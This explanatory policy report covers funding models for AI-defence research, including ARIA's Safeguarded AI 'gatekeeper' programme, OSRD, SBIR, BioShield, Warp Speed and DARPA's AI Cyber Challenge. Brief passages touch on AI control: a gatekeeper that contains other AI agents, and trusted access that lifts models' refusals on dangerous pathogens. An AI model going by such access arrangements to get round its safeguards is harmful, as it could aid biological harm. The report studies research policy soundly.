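ARIA has already dropped part of the plan for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first manager, David Dalrymple, published the original plan in early 2024, and work began in the middle of that year. Dalrymple wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

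For an electricity grid, for instance, engineers would write a mathematical model and a safety rule, such as a maximum chance of a blackout. An AI system would design a controller and a proof that it obeyed the rule, and a much simpler program would check the proof. People would still have to trust the model, because a proof based on an inaccurate model may not hold for the real grid.

The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing the models and checking the proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use those tools, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Other teams would try the system in practice. Two researchers at Oxford, for example, planned to use safety benchmarks to test AI that automates business processes, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

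The gatekeeper needed all of these parts, so they were not rival approaches. If each of three parts has an independent 70 per cent chance of working, the chance that all three work is 34 per cent.

A programme manager with the power to stop a competition may still need somebody else to suggest it. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all been better than expected, and that companies would probably soon develop most of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for. Dalrymple told two colleagues that the programme was likely to choose none of the applicants, but hadn't considered ending the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately. The chief executive agreed.

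The £18 million went to the tools instead. Later events mostly support that decision, since the proofs that Anthropic and Theorem published in October 2026 came from a general-purpose model, not one that a government had trained for the job.

The original plan also relied on political and market assumptions that better mathematics could not have made true. Dalrymple had hoped that countries would agree to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers, which Ammann now considers less likely to happen in time. Gatekeepers are also much less useful if people can get equally dangerous models without them, and ARIA concluded in 2026 that it had been wrong to think such models might not become openly available.

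ARIA then cancelled the planned second round of applications to physical systems and moved the money towards cybersecurity, but let the first-round projects finish on schedule. Cancelling a future round is much easier than ending a contract, because nobody has yet hired staff for the work. One first-round team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Ammann took over as programme manager, and Dalrymple stayed as an adviser.

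Such wide discretion can also lead to awards that are hard to defend. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA gave nearly £9 million to an American company that may no longer be trading, and £10.9 million to an American venture capital firm one day after the firm set up a British subsidiary. Neither award was part of the case for Safeguarded AI. ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in Britain. But a manager who can fund a proposal against the reviewers' advice should have to publish the reasons, at least after the award.

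### Machine-checked software

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for software with machine-checked proofs of its security. Before AI could help with such proofs, verifying seL4, a small operating system core of 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA wants to find out how much AI can speed up verification for software that people would use.

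ARIA planned to give three to six "blue teams" £2.5 million to £3.5 million each and to pay a separate red team £2 million to £3 million to attack their work. The projects run in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a piece of software and proves that it has certain security properties. The red team can watch.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the software and reports what it found.
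3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

One suggested target for verification is the part of a remote-access server that handles connections before users log in. An attacker can send it any data, so a proof would have to show that no sequence of messages lets somebody in without permission. That goes further than proving that a program can't crash. A team that succeeds might then try to verify the whole server.

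Choosing a new target every eight weeks is a sensible response to what happened in 2025. Under a three-year plan, teams could easily end up proving by hand what a new model can prove in an afternoon. But eight weeks may be too short for difficult software, and teams may pick targets they know they can finish.

The red team matters because all the projects assume that the proofs cover what attackers actually do. A proof shows only that software matches its specification, which may leave out a real method of attack. ARIA uses HACMS as a precedent for treating an independent attack as a necessary check on the proof.

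Even complete success would leave many attacks possible. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind of flaw that proofs could remove. The rest comes from attacks such as tampering with a supplier or tricking staff into revealing passwords. ARIA values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide, but that seems too high, because some attackers who could no longer break the software would trick staff instead.

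By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. At the advertised minimum of £2.5 million each, eight awards would use the whole £20 million, leaving nothing for the red team, so ARIA has probably made some smaller awards or added money. It also kept the competition open, with another deadline on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

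ARIA has announced no results from the eight projects. Those that started on schedule in September would have finished their first cycle in late October. The mathematical work is further along. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the theory projects as closed, though a closed project may have finished or ended early. ARIA could make the programme much more informative by publishing every red-team report once the flaws have been fixed, including those from cycles in which the attackers won.

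## Paying for research through contracts, grants and company credits

ARIA's awards to its blue teams cover the cost of trying to build secure software, so a team can lose to the red team and still pay its staff. This is push funding, which pays for research whether or not it succeeds. Governments use it when researchers can't afford to wait for a reward at the end, which is the case for most university laboratories.

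| Form of support | Who chooses the question | Who loses if the research fails | Who pays if it costs more than planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly the researcher | The funder | The researcher |
| Contract that repays costs | Mostly the funder | The funder | The funder, usually up to a limit |
| Support in kind, such as free computing | The researcher, within what the gift can do | The supplier and whoever pays the other costs | The researcher |

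Suppose a team expects to spend £1 million on a tool that detects intruders in hospital networks, but the project costs £1.3 million and the tool doesn't work. With a £1 million grant, the funder loses £1 million and the team has to find the other £300,000. Under a contract that repays all costs, the funder loses £1.3 million. If the team's only funding were £400,000 of free computing from a company, the team would have to find the other £900,000.

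### OSRD's terms

OSRD's agreements combined features of a grant and a contract. The contractor promised to study a stated problem and report by a set date, but chose the method. As Gross and Sampat explain, the contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. OSRD could therefore stop a weak project by letting its contract expire. Contractors almost always began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

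OSRD repaid direct costs, such as wages and materials, and added a payment for overhead, meaning shared running costs such as heating and accounting. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) gives the overhead rates as 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms. If OSRD applied these rates to wages, a university team with $100,000 in wages would have received another $50,000 for overhead, and a company team another $100,000.

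These rates were generous because OSRD wanted institutions to lend it their best people. Gross and Sampat argue that in a crisis, spending too much on research usually does less harm than spending too little. That was a good argument during a world war, but it is weaker for AI-enabled threats, which may last for decades, because a government that always pays emergency rates will get less research for its money.

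Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the government alone decide who would own an invention, and several firms refused to sign. The government was asking them to move their best staff onto its problems at cost, often in fields where they had already spent years and large sums of their own money. Under those terms, it could have licensed a firm's invention to competitors while denying the firm itself a licence.

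After long negotiations, the government offered a clause that gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention. In return, the government got a free, irrevocable licence to make and use the invention for military purposes. The contractor had to report every invention. If it decided not to seek a patent, the government could do so and give the contractor a free licence.

OSRD kept the original clause for projects where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. These included the big university laboratories, so the government had the first claim to inventions from 86 per cent of the radar money. Most medical contracts also used the original clause. Early atomic contracts left ownership with the contractors, but all of them agreed to switch once a bomb looked possible. Many firms in the malaria programme, however, never signed a formal contract, perhaps because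 they did not want to give up their patents.

The compromise won firms' cooperation, but OSRD tried and failed to extend its free licence to all government uses. This limit would matter more in AI defence. If a firm develops a patching tool with public money and the free licence covers only the armed forces, public hospitals will have to buy a tool that taxpayers helped pay for. A modern contract could let the firm sell to private customers but give every public body free use. The firm would probably ask for more money upfront, since public bodies may be a large part of its market.

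### Where the money went

Senator Harley Kilgore criticised OSRD's patent terms and its choice of contractors. He wanted public ownership of the patents and a wider spread of money across the country. Ten universities received 61.5 per cent of OSRD's research spending, including 23 per cent for MIT. Ten firms received another 12.5 per cent, and more than 400 other contractors shared the remainder, about a quarter of the total.

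Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the long-run effects of OSRD funding on patenting. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. They calculated what share of each cluster's patents filed from 1941 to 1948 resulted from OSRD funding, then compared the growth of patenting between 1930 and 1970 in clusters with larger and smaller shares.

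By 1970, the clusters most heavily funded by the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD patents, after allowing for earlier differences. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the war. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level. Most of the later growth came from patentees other than OSRD's contractors. New firms started up or moved in, and employment rose in related industries.

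The similar trends before the war make it less likely that OSRD chose places that were about to boom, though they can't rule it out. Some of the difference may come from inventors who left other counties, so the whole country did not necessarily gain 40 to 50 per cent. But American patenting in OSRD's technologies also grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, which suggests that the country as a whole gained too.

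A government could concentrate its AI defence money in a few strong laboratories, hoping to start an industry that outlives the programme. Doing so would probably widen the gap between rich and poor regions. A rise in patents would not show that hospitals or power grids had become safer.

### Letting firms propose the problem

At OSRD, specialists and military officers usually defined the problem. The US Air Force has more recently tried letting firms propose both the problem and the solution.

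The Air Force pays small firms for research through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Traditionally, it used each competition to seek something very specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The two kinds ran side by side with the same review process, so *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) could compare them.

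Evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the budget determined how many firms won. If there was enough money for 20 awards, the firms ranked 20th and 21st were probably about equally good, but only one got an award. If firms just above the cutoff later did better than firms just below it, the award is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

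The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until early 2023. The averages in the table are approximate.

| Later result | Average for the sample | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a traditional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 17% | Up 11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
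| Venture capital investment | 7% | Up 12 points | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | 11% | Up 8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Further SBIR awards | Not comparable | No effect | More likely |

The last row matters because the Air Force wanted SBIR to lead to technology it could use. Officials had complained for years about "SBIR mills", firms that relied on one research award after another and rarely produced anything for the armed forces.

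Open awards were also cheaper, at about $50,000 for three months' work compared with $150,000 for nine months. Dividing $50,000 by the 11.4-percentage-point effect gives a cost of roughly $440,000 for each additional firm that won a military contract. The true cost is higher because winners could also receive a second award of $300,000 to $2 million.

Openness seems to help even when the applicants are similar. Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, which could have explained their better results. But Howell and colleagues found that the gap between open and traditional awards remained large among 507 firms that had applied for both, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. The less specific traditional competitions also produced better patent results than the very specific ones.

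The figure for military contracts is harder to interpret because it counts any later contract outside SBIR, even one for a different technology. Aevum, a firm that designs rockets launched from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, probably too soon for the research to have made much difference. Comparing winners with near-winners corrects for such coincidences on average, because firms that narrowly miss an award win unrelated contracts too. But an award could raise a firm's chances of winning contracts by introducing it to military buyers, without improving its technology.

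SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology firms, objected that an early version of the study did not compare open awards with the traditional programme. The later version largely answers this objection by estimating the effects of the two together. Each side had a stake in the result, since SBTC defends the traditional programme and one of the four researchers worked for the Air Force.

Howell and colleagues think open competitions work partly because firms know about technologies that officials don't. Firms can also adapt something they are already developing for civilian customers, and an award helps them persuade investors that the armed forces may buy it. Microeconomic Insights suggests that the approach works best for modular technologies that have civilian markets and are easy for new firms to enter. Software for cyber defence fits this description well, unlike vaccine manufacturing,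 where a new firm would need an expensive factory.

Officials could write a call for AI defence proposals that specifies the result and leaves the method open. For example, they could invite any proposal for getting critical updates installed in 90 per cent of a region's hospitals within two weeks. One firm might propose an AI agent that tests updates overnight, and another might propose a service that replaces old equipment. Officials would still need narrow calls for problems that outsiders can't see, such as a weakness in a classified network.

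Hospitals buy separately, so an open call for hospital tools should involve several hospitals from the start. The funder could make many small awards first and reserve larger sums for tools that have worked in a real hospital.

### The companies' pledges to the AI Biosecurity Lab

Most of the support announced for AIBL is in kind. The Cabinet Office put the total at up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government money. OpenAI pledged £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic pledged up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will also help, but the government did not give a value for their contributions.

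A model credit is a prepaid allowance for using an AI company's models. Companies usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and the credit covers these charges until it runs out. Researchers can't use it for other costs, such as a virologist's salary or a laboratory freezer.

Credits can cost a company much less than their list price. Suppose it charges £10 for model use that costs £3 in electricity and hardware. If AIBL uses £100 million of credits, the company spends £30 million. If AIBL uses only half of them, the company spends £15 million but still gets publicity for a £100 million pledge. The real cost would be closer to the list price if a shortage of computing power forced the company to turn away paying customers.

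If AIBL would otherwise have spent £20 million on models, the pledges free that money for staff and laboratories. The remaining £180 million of model use has some value to AIBL, but less than its list price, because AIBL would not have bought it.

£200 million in model credits is also a lot for a new laboratory to use. If 100 researchers spread it over five years, each would have £400,000 a year. AI agents running continuously might use that much, but the laboratory would still have to test their proposals. If the models generate 1,000 possible vaccines and the laboratory can test 50, more credits will help only if they help it choose a better 50.

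Access to the models may be the most valuable part of the pledges. The public versions of leading models refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens, and ordinary customers can't remove those limits by paying more. Trusted access could let AIBL's scientists get answers to such questions, and the companies' engineers could help them make the answers reliable.

### Dependence on the suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic also make some of the products that create the risk. Suppose AIBL's researchers found that a supplier's newest model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Publishing the result might delay a product worth billions of pounds, and the supplier would control a tool that AIBL used every day. AIBL's director might soften the report without the company asking.

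Free credits could also influence what AIBL studies. Research on filtering indoor air, for example, needs builders and air sensors more than AI models. A vaccine project would use far more of the credits, so it would look cheaper to AIBL even if cleaner air saved more lives per pound.

The government and the companies also have personal links. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford praising AIBL. Clifford leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, and people who understand both sides can be useful, but the public will have more reason to trust AIBL if published rules protect its independence.

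AIBL should probably still accept the help. Without it, the Lab might have to study AI-enabled threats without the best available models. The companies also have a strong interest in preventing a biological attack involving their products. And AISI has the main responsibility for testing models, so AIBL should rarely have to judge its own suppliers.

The government could gain some independence from the companies by paying for the model use. If the companies' costs were 30 per cent of the list price, as in the example, covering those costs for all £200 million of use would take £60 million. That is more than half of AIBL's public money, so it would make more sense to pay only for the most sensitive work, such as studies of whether a supplier's own model is dangerous.

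The Cabinet Office's announcement does not say when the credits expire, who will own the results or whether a company can withdraw. AIBL could settle these questions in agreements with the following terms:

- AIBL uses at least two suppliers for important work, and regularly repeats some of it with an open-weight model on its own computers to check that it could switch.
- AIBL's scientists choose the research, with advice from a committee on which the suppliers' employees have no vote.
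- Suppliers can read a paper 30 days before publication and point out errors or security dangers, but they cannot block it.
- A supplier gives a year's notice before ending access.
- Credits give the supplier no rights over AIBL's inventions.
- AIBL publishes how much of each pledge it has used.

The rule on inventions matters because OSRD claimed ownership where it had supplied much of the equipment. An AI company could make the same argument about a vaccine designed using its model.

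Even good agreements would leave some problems. A supplier could keep to its contract and still give AIBL new models a few months late. Using several AI companies protects AIBL if one of them leaves, but they all benefit from research that presents AI as the solution. Philanthropic donations would reduce this bias only if the donors had no large stake in AI companies.

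## Paying for results through prizes and purchase commitments

Pull funding is money promised for a result, so most of the risk of failure falls on the researchers instead of the government. A firm that spends five years on a vaccine and fails gets nothing.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, lists several forms of pull funding. A prize goes to the first or best team to pass a stated test. A milestone payment rewards an intermediate result, such as finishing a clinical trial. In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if somebody develops it. Britain has recently announced advance purchase commitments for AI hardware, among other things.

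Governments still use push funding for most research. A designer of one purchase commitment, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*, thinks this is partly because officials find it hard to imagine paying for something that doesn't exist yet.

### When a firm will take part

A firm has a financial reason to attempt a project only if the reward multiplied by the chance of success is greater than the project's cost. Suppose a project costs £40 million and has a 25 per cent chance of success. A reward of £160 million would be worth £40 million on average, so the firm would only break even. To expect a profit, the firm would need more than £160 million left from the reward after paying to make and deliver the product.

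Waiting and competition both raise that figure. If the firm spends the £40 million now, receives the reward in five years and its investors want a 10 per cent annual return, the reward must be about £258 million. If there is no delay but the firm has one equally good rival for a single prize, its chance of winning falls to about 22 per cent and the reward must be about £183 million.

A firm that can stop a failing project early needs a smaller reward. Suppose the first £10 million pays for a test that half of projects fail, and the other £30 million gives those that pass a 50 per cent chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 25 per cent, but the expected cost is only £25 million, because half the time the firm never spends the £30 million. The firm therefore needs a reward above £100 million. A £15 million milestone payment for passing the test would reduce the necessary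 final reward to £70 million. The government would spend the same on average, but the firm would have to borrow less.

Officials rarely know a project's cost or its chance of success. The Center for Global Development points out that if officials offer too little, serious firms stay away, and if they offer too much, they waste public money.

### Broken promises and poor specifications

The firm also has to believe that the government will keep its promise, or it will not start development. Suppose it spends £100 million developing a vaccine because a government has promised to buy 20 million doses at £10 each. Each dose costs £2 to make, so the firm expects a profit of £60 million. Once the vaccine exists, the government offers £4 a dose instead. Selling at that price earns the firm £40 million more than refusing, because it has already spent the £100 million either way, so it may well accept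 and lose £60 million overall.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) analyses one solution, in which donors put money into a fund that cannot be used for anything else. The fund adds a subsidy to the price of each dose that a poor country buys. A right to sue the buyer would also make the promise more credible.

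The buyer also has to describe a good product years before anyone has made one, so a prize can go to a product that passes the test but is useless. For example, a prize for finding the most flaws in hospital software might go to a tool that reports thousands of trivial ones. Kremer and colleagues propose making the user pay a small part of the price. If a hospital had to pay a tenth of the tool's price, it would refuse a useless one, and the maker would not receive the subsidy. The payment has to be small, or the poorest hospitals will refuse good tools as well.

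A purchase commitment can also lead a firm to develop a product without building enough capacity to supply it quickly. Suppose a fund of £200 million pays £10 a dose for 20 million doses, and only one firm makes the vaccine. The firm could collect the whole fund in one year with a large factory or in four years with a small one. If the fund earns interest, the firm loses nothing by waiting, so the fund gives it no reason to build the large factory. Kremer and colleagues show that it works better to give each firm a share of the fund based on how many doses it promises to supply each year.

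Donors used that design for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. They pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and by 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccines. The vaccines were already in late-stage development when the donors made their pledge, so the scheme mainly tested whether a commitment could increase supply and is weaker evidence that a commitment can lead to an invention.

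### Project BioShield

In 2001, anthrax spores mailed to American politicians and journalists made 22 people ill and killed five of them. Congress responded in 2004 with Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion programme to buy medical countermeasures for a national stockpile. The government could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected a product to be licensed, but it paid only on delivery.

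The first and largest contract went to VaxGen, a small biotechnology firm, in November 2004. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, with the first 25 million due within two years. The existing vaccine took six doses over 18 months, and officials wanted one that took three at most.

VaxGen never delivered a dose. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated why in *Project Bioshield* (2007). It found that the health department had signed the purchase contract much too early, when VaxGen was still working under two government development contracts and had not shown that its vaccine would stay stable in storage. Officials then cancelled some of the development work to free money for earlier tasks that were going badly.

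The two sides also judged the chance of success very differently. Officials told GAO they had been 80 to 90 per cent confident, while a senior person at VaxGen put the chance at 10 to 15 per cent. Industry experts thought a vaccine at that stage typically had about a 30 per cent chance and needed another five to eight years.

VaxGen's decision to sign makes some sense despite its own low estimate of its chances. A 10 to 15 per cent chance of $877.5 million is worth between $88 million and $132 million before production costs, and the government was already paying for much of the development. VaxGen also hoped that officials would be flexible about the deadline. They extended it by two years, but the firm never had more than 120 staff, and many key employees left, including its chief scientist.

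The specification was unclear too. When VaxGen signed, nobody knew what data regulators would require before allowing emergency use of the vaccine, and officials changed their minds about how they would use it. In November 2006 regulators stopped VaxGen's next trial because of the stability problem. The government cancelled the contract on 19 December, the day after VaxGen missed its deadline for starting the trial, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006).

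The payment rule saved taxpayers from paying $877.5 million for a vaccine that didn't work, but the country had lost two years and still had to rely on the old vaccine. Payment on delivery also seems to have discouraged the firms most likely to succeed. According to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*, the government had hoped to attract large drug companies but mostly got small ones. A purchase commitment guarantees a buyer if the product works, but the firm still bears the risk of failure, which a small firm may not survive.

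On the day of the cancellation, President Bush signed a reform that let the government pay up to half of a contract at milestones before delivery. It also set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund the expensive late stages of development. Later contracts were more successful. In 2007, for example, BioShield ordered 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine from the Danish firm Bavarian Nordic and paid part of the price in advance. Regulators approved the vaccine in 2019, and doctors used it against mpox in 2022.

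### Operation Warp Speed

The United States used all of these methods together in 2020. On 15 May the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments that aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, who used to run vaccine research at the drug company GSK, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna of the US Army led supply and distribution.

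Slaoui's team looked for vaccines with good early data that could enter large trials by November 2020 and show whether they worked by mid-2021. The makers also had to be able to produce more than 100 million doses by then. To avoid depending on one technology, the team considered four and chose two vaccines from each of three, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains:

- mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's own cells build a protein from the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. No mRNA vaccine had ever received a licence.
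- Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus.
- Protein vaccines contain the protein itself. This was the oldest of the three technologies.

The fourth technology used a weakened virus that can still multiply. Merck was developing two vaccines of this kind and abandoned both in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses.

The table shows the first large production contract with each company, using figures from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Each contract covered 100 million doses.

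| Company | Technology | Value and date | When the government paid | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95bn, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorisation | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2bn, August 2020 | At milestones | December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1.0bn, August 2020 | At milestones | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2bn, October 2020 | At milestones | Never |
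| Novavax | Protein | $1.6bn, July 2020 | At milestones | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $1.8bn, July 2020 | At milestones | Never |

Pfizer's contract was almost pure pull funding. The company took no American development money, and if it had given up because the vaccine was unsafe or didn't work, the government would have owed it nothing. Pfizer could afford that risk because it was one of the largest drug companies in the world. It also had other public help, since the German government supported BioNTech's development work and all six American programmes had priority over other customers for scarce supplies.

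Moderna had never sold a product and needed money much sooner. The health department gave it $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. Under the August contract, the government paid $12.25 a dose in stages, with a bonus of $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. They did so on 18 December, a week after authorising Pfizer's, so Moderna qualified for a bonus of $300 million. Including the bonus and the April money, the first 100 million doses of Moderna's vaccine cost about $19.55 each, close to Pfizer's price of $19.50. The government later gave Moderna more development money, which raised the cost further.

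Funding development also gave the government information and control. Moderna and the four other companies that took development money let officials into their factories to watch for production problems, but Pfizer, which took none, did not. The five companies also agreed to license another manufacturer to make their vaccines for the government if they stopped making them. Officials couldn't get Pfizer to agree to this because the government had played no part in developing its vaccine.

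Most of the speed came from carrying out development steps at the same time. A company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and for good results before starting large-scale production. Under Warp Speed, companies combined or overlapped trial phases and began large-scale production while trials were still going on. GAO found that they otherwise mostly followed normal practice and did not skip early safety tests in people. The extra risk was mainly financial, since the vaccine already produced would have been wasted if a trial had failed.

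Without years of earlier push funding for research, the purchase contracts would have had much less technology to draw on. GAO notes that DARPA had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology.

The first Americans outside clinical trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists had published the virus's genetic code. Production was slower than planned. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had promised to deliver by the end of March. Factories waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. The Army's engineers oversaw work to expand capacity, and the Defense Department arranged to lend 16 quality-control staff to two plants. Janssen and AstraZeneca relied on the same contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, whose workers mixed up ingredients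 from the two vaccines and ruined about 15 million Janssen doses.

By late March 2021 the US government had distributed about 180 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and more than 91 million people had received at least one. GAO also criticised the last stage of distribution because states often didn't know how many doses they would get or when.

By then the government had committed at least $20 billion. The first production contracts with AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi were worth $4.6 billion, more than half the value of all six such contracts, and none of the three companies had an authorised vaccine in the United States when GAO reported in April 2021. Regulators later restricted Janssen's vaccine because it caused rare but dangerous blood clots. The spending was still reasonable as insurance. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Sampat and Gross, 2021) puts the worldwide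 economic loss from the pandemic at about $10 billion a day, so $20 billion was about two days' loss.

Warp Speed's contracts could refer to the Food and Drug Administration's decision on whether each vaccine worked. The agency did not belong to the programme, and it used trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. This arrangement would be hard to reproduce in cyber defence, because no regulator certifies that a security tool prevents break-ins. Proposed versions of Warp Speed for cyber defence would need a judge of similar authority.

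### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA had no existing way to judge results, so it built its own test. Its AI Cyber Challenge, run with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, offered prizes for AI systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew which flaws the systems should find.

DARPA put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Only $8.5 million depended on the final, with $4 million for the winner, $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third. Earlier, DARPA had given seven small companies $1 million each to build their entries and the seven finalists $2 million each. Like Warp Speed, the contest therefore mixed push and pull funding, which let small teams compete without depending entirely on the final week in August 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also donated model credits.

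Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Several of them come from universities and companies that competed or helped to run it, so they know it well but are not neutral. Teams each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. Each team's system then worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 tasks, with internet access only to the approved models and the resources it needed to run.

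Teams scored points for each kind of work:

| Work | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct judgement on whether another tool's warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Points fell over time, from six for a patch at the start to three at the deadline. Teams with many wrong answers lost part of their score. These rules rewarded repair much more than discovery, which was a good choice because many known flaws remain unfixed.

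In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had first proved the flaw itself, which was unfair to teams that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organisers learned from this and, in the final, tested each patch against the proofs from every team. They also held three unscored practice rounds.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
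| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 25 |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported 18 real flaws (ones that nobody had planted) in the final, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patches.

Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the security firm Trail of Bits. Much of the gap came from reliability. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably caused two of the strongest rival systems to stop scoring. Theori, which came third, would have been second without its penalty for wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied fairly basic methods reliably could have reached the top three.

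DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, judgement or linked report as a task, so this is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000, which at $152 per task implies about 2,360 successes. Seven teams working on 63 flaws could not have achieved nearly that many without duplicates, so the count probably includes them. One team submitted over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. That is still cheap for security work, though it excludes the prizes and two years of development.

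To accept a prize, finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. The public therefore got the systems as well as what they produced, whereas Warp Speed left the vaccine formulas with the companies.

### From the contest to ordinary systems

Some patches that passed the contest's automatic checks were still bad repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws, with proof of each one, to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, running a model from early 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but two experts who read them rejected 20. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash but left the underlying mistake in place. Bad patches from the experiment and the contest also made an image program draw the wrong colours and another program leak memory. The contest's two highest-placed teams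 did better, but 16 to 21 per cent of their patches were still wrong.

This is another example of the specification problem, and checking is the expensive part of solving it. The experiment used $119.53 of model credits, less than $4 for each of the 33 good patches, but the experts' review took a week of work.

The contest was also easier than ordinary security work. Almost all the programs came with test equipment that volunteers had built, and the organisers left five tasks out of the scoring because those tasks lacked it. The source code was always available, but the maker of a hospital scanner may supply only the finished machine code. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to examine medical devices. The contest systems wrote patches in 45 minutes on average, but nobody had to persuade an owner to install them. American hospitals take more than a year to apply a patch.

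DARPA set aside $1.4 million for a second prize to bring the tools closer to real use. It offered finalists up to $10,000 per project for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Infrastructure companies were less interested, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some didn't see how the tools would work on their equipment, and others thought their own staff were good enough. Britain's planned fund for AI security companies, part of its National Cyber Shield, could have the same problem if it rewards good tools without paying anyone to adopt them.

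The 2025 scores are now a poor guide to what AI can do. Anthropic's main scanning programme has identified more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, compared with the contest's 25 real flaws. The comparison is unfair to the finalists, who had less than a week and much less money. Even so, newer models are clearly much more capable than the contest's systems, as the discovery of the PHP flaws also suggests.

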